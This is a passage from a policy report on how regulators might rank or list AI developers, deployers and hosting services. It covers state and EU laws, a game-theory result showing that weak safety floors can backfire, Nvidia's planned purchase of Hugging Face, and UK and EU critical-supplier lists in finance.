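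These rules work less well when the provider is hard to reach. Longpre and colleagues found that models published by individuals without a declared organisation accounted for about a third of recent Hugging Face downloads. Some of these individuals may be using pseudonyms, and those who qualify for the open-source exemption don't need a European representative. A company may also close while people are still using its model. A model could therefore rank near the top of a list with nobody to carry out the duties. The regulator could still test it, publish the results and warn the organisations running it. Anything more would probably require duties for hosts or deployers.

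### Developer laws in the American states

Since the veto of S.B. 1047, American states have shifted from regulating models towards regulating companies. California's S.B. 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, face the strictest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

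New York's legislature passed the first version of its RAISE Act in 2025. That version covered developers based on their spending on training compute instead of their revenue, and it also covered some models distilled from very large ones. Later amendments brought its definitions close to California's, and the law takes effect in January 2027. In mid-2025, Illinois legislators were considering a bill that would also have focused on companies. Bommasani and colleagues write that it would have required developers to publish safety protocols and undergo annual outside audits.

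| Rule or proposal | What brings a model or developer under it | Does the model's reach count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over $10^{25}$ operations, or designation by the Commission | Yes, in a designation |
| S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | Over $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million in training costs | No |
| S.B. 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Over $10^{26}$ operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Only if it brings in revenue |
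| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | Over $1 billion a year in research spending | No |

California's law requires a developer to publish information about a new frontier model when it makes the model available for others to use or modify, including by publishing the weights. But whether a developer falls in the stricter tier doesn't depend on how many models it has released, how often people download them or how many other models are derived from them.

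Suppose B trains its next model with $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, publishes the weights and earns $40 million a year from support contracts. B would stay outside the stricter tier even if hospitals on three continents used the model. If B instead kept the weights private and charged the same hospitals for API access, it could correct the medicine error for all of them overnight, yet its revenue might pass $500 million and bring it into the stricter tier.

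## Should deployers and hosting services be ranked instead?

When a model leaves a medicine out of a discharge summary, the hospital using the model is best placed to correct the error before the patient goes home. The developer may never have heard of the hospital. A regulator could therefore rank the organisations that use models, or the services that run models for them.

### What a deployer controls

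A hospital decides whether to use AI for discharge summaries. It can have a doctor check every draft, avoid using the tool for patients with complicated prescriptions, or switch it off the same day if something goes wrong. A developer loses most of its controls when it publishes a model's weights, but the hospital keeps all of these options.

The danger also depends largely on the task the deployer chooses. The same base model might write a car park notice in one office and a list of heart medicines in another, and only the deployers know how it is being used. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published by Fast Company Middle East, the researcher Benjamin Laufer gives a similar example of software that summarises doctors' notes. The company that builds the software can test it on clinical material, arrange human review and monitor errors, but the developer of the base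 model can't anticipate every clinical use.

Deployers are also easy for the authorities to reach. A hospital has an address, a licence and a health regulator, whereas the uploader of a fine-tuned model may be anonymous. Courts can hold deployers responsible without tracing the model, as in the Air Canada passenger's case.

### Many small organisations with little to go on

How many deployers a ranking would need depends on the sector. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The ten firms with the most AI systems had 43% of all the systems in the survey, while almost half of the firms had ten or fewer. A short list of deployers could therefore cover a good part of the AI systems in British finance. However, firms rated only about 7% of their systems as highly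 important, so the number of systems a firm has is weak evidence of how much damage its AI could do.

Banks already have supervisors who know them well. There are far more hospitals, schools and small law firms, and a ranking by size would leave most of them out even if together they accounted for most of the use.

The survey also suggests that deployers often know little about the AI systems they buy. Only 24% of the firms reported deep knowledge of systems from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the highly important systems, up from 35% in 2024. If banks with risk management departments rely on suppliers' assurances, a small clinic probably would too.

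Even a careful deployer may see too few errors to recognise a flaw in the base model. Suppose the model leaves out a medicine in one of every 2,000 summaries, and a hospital produces 500 summaries a month. The hospital would expect one such error every four months, and its staff might put each one down to bad luck. If a hosting service ran the model for 200 similar hospitals, it would process 100,000 summaries a month, about 50 of them faulty:

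$$\frac{200 \times 500}{2{,}000} = 50$$

The pattern would be much easier to find in the combined records, but the host may have no permission to read them and no doctors to assess them. A regulator that ranked deployers would still need somebody to collect error reports from every deployer, including the unranked ones.

### What European law will require of deployers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems. The category covers uses listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications and assessing whether someone should get a loan. It also covers AI in certain products, including medical devices, that already need approval from an outside body.

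Deployers must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they think it presents a serious risk, they must stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities. Employers must inform workers before using such a system on them. Public bodies and some private firms, including lenders that assess borrowers' creditworthiness, must consider the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use a system.

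The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Developers of general-purpose models already face fines, so for more than a year European enforcement will fall much more on developers than on deployers.

The hospital's duties depend on whether its drafting tool counts as a medical device that needs outside approval. Software that only drafts letters for a doctor to sign might not. If the tool does count, a village clinic and a group of 50 hospitals will have largely the same obligations, because the Act sorts deployers by what they use AI for, with little regard to how many people they serve. Public authorities will have to register their use of most of the listed systems in an EU database. That could give regulators an official count of at least some deployers, which nobody has for open models.

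### How a rule for one firm can make a product less safe

A developer may respond to rules for deployers by doing less itself. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party anticipates what the others will do. Their game has two firms. A generalist makes a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for one market, like the software firm that sells to hospitals. It proceeds in four steps:

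1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The firms agree how to share the revenue from the finished product.
3. The generalist decides how safe to make the base model.
4. The specialist decides how much safety to add.

Either firm can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The generalist brings it to $\beta_0$ and the specialist raises it to $\beta_1$. Their profits are:

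$$U_G = \delta r\beta_1 - c_0\beta_0^2 \qquad U_D = (1-\delta) r\beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

$U_G$ is the generalist's profit and $U_D$ is the specialist's. The generalist receives a share $\delta$ of the revenue, and each unit of safety brings in revenue $r$, so customers pay more for a safer product. The constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ set how expensive safety is for each firm. Costs rise with the square of the effort, so each improvement costs more than the last.

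Laufer and colleagues work through a case in which $r$, $c_0$ and $c_1$ all equal 1. If the firms share the revenue equally and face no rules, each contributes 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Each firm earns 0.50 × 0.50 in revenue and spends 0.25², leaving a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires a level of 0.49 from the specialist alone, slightly below what the two firms were already achieving. The generalist knows that the specialist can no longer sell a product below 0.49. If the generalist contributes nothing, the specialist has to do all the work, at a cost of 0.49², or 0.2401. Its share of the revenue is 0.245, so it will still go ahead for a tiny profit. The generalist collects 0.245 without spending anything, which is more than its earlier 0.1875. The finished product is therefore slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

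The table applies the paper's formulas to other floors, with the revenue still shared equally.

| Floor | Generalist contributes | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
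| Generalist 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A floor of 0.30 changes nothing, because the generalist would earn only 0.15 by leaving all the work to the specialist. Once the floor passes 0.375, the generalist earns more by doing nothing. A floor just above 0.375 lowers safety by almost a quarter, more than the floor of 0.49 does. A floor above 0.50 can't lower safety, since any product that meets it is at least as safe as the unregulated one.

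With a floor of 0.60, however, the specialist's profit falls to zero while the generalist earns more than it would without rules. A large developer might therefore welcome strict duties for the firms that build on its model. Small specialists might leave the market because they would have no profit left to cover a mistake in their estimates.

The firms can also renegotiate after the regulator announces the floor, as they do in the paper's calculation for 0.49. They choose the revenue split that maximizes their combined profit, which raises the generalist's share to about 88%. Each firm then contributes 0.245, so the generalist cuts back only slightly, but safety still ends at 0.49 and the specialist earns nothing.

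Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist will backfire whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. A wider range of floors backfires when the generalist has a larger share. They found the same effect in simulations where the firms chose performance as well as safety. In one illustration with three specialists in different markets, a floor on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe.

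### Rules for both firms

The last row of the table is also the paper's example, in which the generalist must reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00. Safety doubles compared with the unregulated case, and both firms earn more.

They could have agreed to do this without a regulator, but the specialist would have had a reason to break the agreement. Once the generalist had brought the model to 0.50, the specialist could add 0.25 instead of the promised 0.50 and increase its profit from 0.25 to about 0.31. The generalist's profit would fall to 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement. Expecting this, the generalist would not make the larger investment without the floors, which make each firm's promise believable.

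Laufer notes in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. It also assumes perfect compliance and a regulator that can reduce safety to a number. A real regulator might not know whether its safety floor was above or below what firms would have done anyway, which determines whether the rule helps or backfires.

A more important assumption for the medicine error is that the specialist in the game can always make up for what the generalist leaves undone by spending more. A real software firm may be unable to remove a flaw it doesn't know about. Its product could then pass the regulator's test and still be dangerous, so the game may understate the harm when a developer cuts back.

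The result also fits API access better than open weights. It requires the developer to receive a share of the specialist's revenue, and the developer of a freely downloadable model usually receives none. If $\delta$ is set to zero in the formulas, the developer has no reason to invest in safety, with or without rules, so a floor for the specialist can't backfire by reducing the developer's effort. Real developers of open models do invest in safety, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so they must have motives that the game leaves out, such as reputation and the hope of selling other products. Whether rules for deployers would weaken those motives is an open question.

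### Repositories, clouds and inference services

Three kinds of host operate between developers and deployers. A model repository, such as Hugging Face, stores files for people to download. A cloud platform rents out computers on which customers can run whatever they like. An inference service runs the model itself and charges customers for the text it processes. Some companies do all three, but they have different information and powers in each role.

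| Service | What it can see | What it can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repository | Downloads, accounts and uploaders' descriptions | Remove a model, add a warning or require identification | Copies already downloaded or posted elsewhere |
| Cloud platform | Who pays and how much computing they rent | Check customers' identities and close accounts | Usually, which model a customer runs and why |
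| Inference service | Which model it runs and every request | Filter requests, ban customers, replace a model and report use | Any use on other services or private computers |

An inference service has nearly all the controls a developer has over its own API. If it runs an open model for 300 hospitals, it can install a corrected version for all of them at once, although it can't repair a customer's own fine-tune. It could also report how many tokens it processed for each base model, which would help a regulator that ranked model lineages.

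However, a host is easier to replace than a developer. Customers of a closed model depend on the few companies allowed to run it. If a service that runs an open model fails or raises its prices, customers can move to another that runs the same weights. The substitutability part of a bank-style score should therefore count against hosts less than against operators of closed models.

The same ease of movement helps people avoid controls. If a regulator made the largest inference services check their customers, a fraudster could use a smaller or foreign service, or run the model on a rented computer. Banks reduced their capital requirements by moving loans to conduits. Customers could similarly avoid listed hosts by running open models elsewhere, without setting up a new company.

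### Which models can run privately

The size of a model limits how easily its users can do without a host. The weights alone need an amount of memory equal to the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes:

$$10^{12} \times 0.5 = 5 \times 10^{11}\ \text{bytes}$$

A powerful graphics card for a home computer has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, so a private user would need at least 16 cards. A model with 7 billion parameters needs only 3.5 gigabytes and can run on an ordinary laptop.

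Tse and colleagues think misuse of the largest open models is mainly a concern with well-resourced groups, since running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and skill. Hosts are useful points of control for those models, at least until hardware improves or developers fit similar abilities into smaller ones. They are much less useful for small models, which received about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted. A hospital might also have a good reason to run a large model privately, such as keeping patient records on its own premises, and a regulator would not want to discourage that.

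### Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the most important repository, may soon belong to Nvidia, which has interests in several parts of AI. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion. According to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*, this includes about $1 billion in shares to encourage staff to stay. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reported that the platform has more than three million models and 18 million developers, and that over 200,000 companies use it.

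Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to every model builder and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. Critics replied that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models on the platform run fastest on its own hardware. Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, recalled that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the previous year and has called "concentration of power" the biggest risk in AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*, Delangue approached Huang about the sale.

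Nvidia has not yet completed its purchase of Hugging Face and expects to do so in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reported that the US Department of Justice had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. The inquiries are part of a wider examination of Nvidia's conduct and may lead to no action.

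The sale would raise the question of which businesses a ranking should treat as one group. Nvidia already supplies chips to other developers and publishes its own models, including more than 500 on Hugging Face. If regulators scored the whole group, its importance would jump when the deal closed, even though nobody would be using any model differently. If they scored developers, hosts and chip suppliers separately, they could miss what the combined company might do, such as favouring its own models in the repository's search results.

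The sale would also give Nvidia control of the best data for ranking open models. In a bank-style score based on downloads, Nvidia's models would fall just above or just below the cut-off, depending on how the regulator counted. The regulator would rely on Nvidia's subsidiary for the figures that determine whether Nvidia is on the list. Banks report their own figures too, but auditors check their accounts. A regulator that used download counts would need the right to inspect the original logs and a fixed definition of a download.

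### How finance lists its technology suppliers

Financial regulators have faced a similar problem. Thousands of banks and insurers rent computing from a few companies that are not financial firms, so a single failure can affect many of them at once. In October 2025, a cloud outage hit numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The EU and the UK now keep lists of critical suppliers and supervise them directly.

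The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Under it, European financial authorities consider four things when they decide whether a technology supplier is critical:

- how much a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services
- how important the financial firms that rely on it are
- whether they depend on it for critical functions
- how easily they could replace it

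To assess how important a supplier's customers are, the authorities count how many of them are systemically important banks. A ranking of banks therefore helps identify critical firms that are not banks.

The first list, in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, and there were still 19 in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as SAP, IBM, Bloomberg, Deutsche Telekom and the data-centre company Equinix, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Hugging Face. The authorities can request documents from suppliers, inspect them, recommend changes, and fine those that refuse to cooperate.

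DORA also requires every financial firm to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to the authorities. These registers supply the data for the list. Customers report whom they depend on, so the regulator doesn't have to rely on the suppliers' own claims. This method is promising for AI, because hospitals could report which models and hosts they use. But a hospital that downloads an open model may have no contract to record. An AI register would therefore have to include the name and version of the base model, even for models the organisation runs itself, and software suppliers would have to tell their customers which base model they had used.

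### The British list

Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can add a supplier to the UK's list of "critical third parties" if the supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury considers how important the supplier's services are, and how many and what types of firms use them. The process usually begins with a recommendation from a financial regulator and takes up to six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. The company has three months to make its case, and the Treasury then has three more to decide.

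The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The additions include suppliers of investment software and payment services. The government expects the list to stay short.

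Designated companies must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). The regulators oversee only the services that matter to finance, and financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. In the terms of Laufer and colleagues' game, suppliers and financial firms both have duties, which should make it harder for either to leave the work to the other. This is only an analogy, since the British rules concern whether services keep running.

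The British list includes no independent AI developer or model repository. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models and host other companies' models, but regulators listed them for their cloud services. Google Cloud's listing does not put Google's Gemini models under Bank of England supervision.

That may change. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended designating AI and cloud providers considered critical to finance. It welcomed the July list but said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use expands, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). Financial firms seem to share the concern. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 40% now rate dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern, and firms expect that share to reach 63% within three years.

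Both lists only name suppliers, without ranking them or giving them public scores. This suits AI hosts better than the bank score would, because regulators would need only enough data to recognise a few obviously important services.

### Which harms such lists would catch

A list of hosts would work best against the risk of losing a service. If one inference company ran the drafting tools of half a country's hospitals, regulators could make it test its backups and help customers prepare to switch providers. Large deployers could plan how to work without the tool. Regulators already use the British and European lists this way for cloud computing, and extending them to inference services would need little new theory.

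A list of hosts would speed up warnings and corrections for flaws in widely used models. If the developer found the medicine error, for example, the listed services could tell the regulator within a day how many customers used the affected model, and could contact all of them. But someone would still have to discover the error, and neither a host nor a single hospital is likely to. Lists of critical suppliers are generally used to check whether a service is running, and a service whose model omits a medicine would pass that check.

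In the invented market with hospitals' private copies, listing the two largest services would still leave out 60% of the use of B's lineage.

Separate lists for each sector would leave another gap. If 5% of hospitals, 5% of banks and 5% of schools used the same inference service, no sector's regulator would have much reason to designate it, even though its failure would affect all three. A single list of hosts for the whole economy would avoid this. Large deployers are better suited to sector lists, because a health regulator, unlike a bank supervisor, can judge how important a hospital group is.

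The lists would help prevent deliberate misuse of large models but do little about small ones. Listed inference services could check customers, keep logs and share the names of banned accounts, making it harder for a fraudster to move between services. These services couldn't stop people who make abuse imagery on their own computers. Repositories can delete the altered image generators those people rely on, so it makes sense to list repositories even though they can't see how people use the files.

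Ranking deployers by size would miss "nudify" apps. Each operator may be tiny, but together they harm many people. A ban on offering the service would cover every operator. A European ban of this kind, on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, will begin to apply in December 2026.

The test incidents of 2026 would escape both lists, because no outside host or ordinary deployer was running the models.
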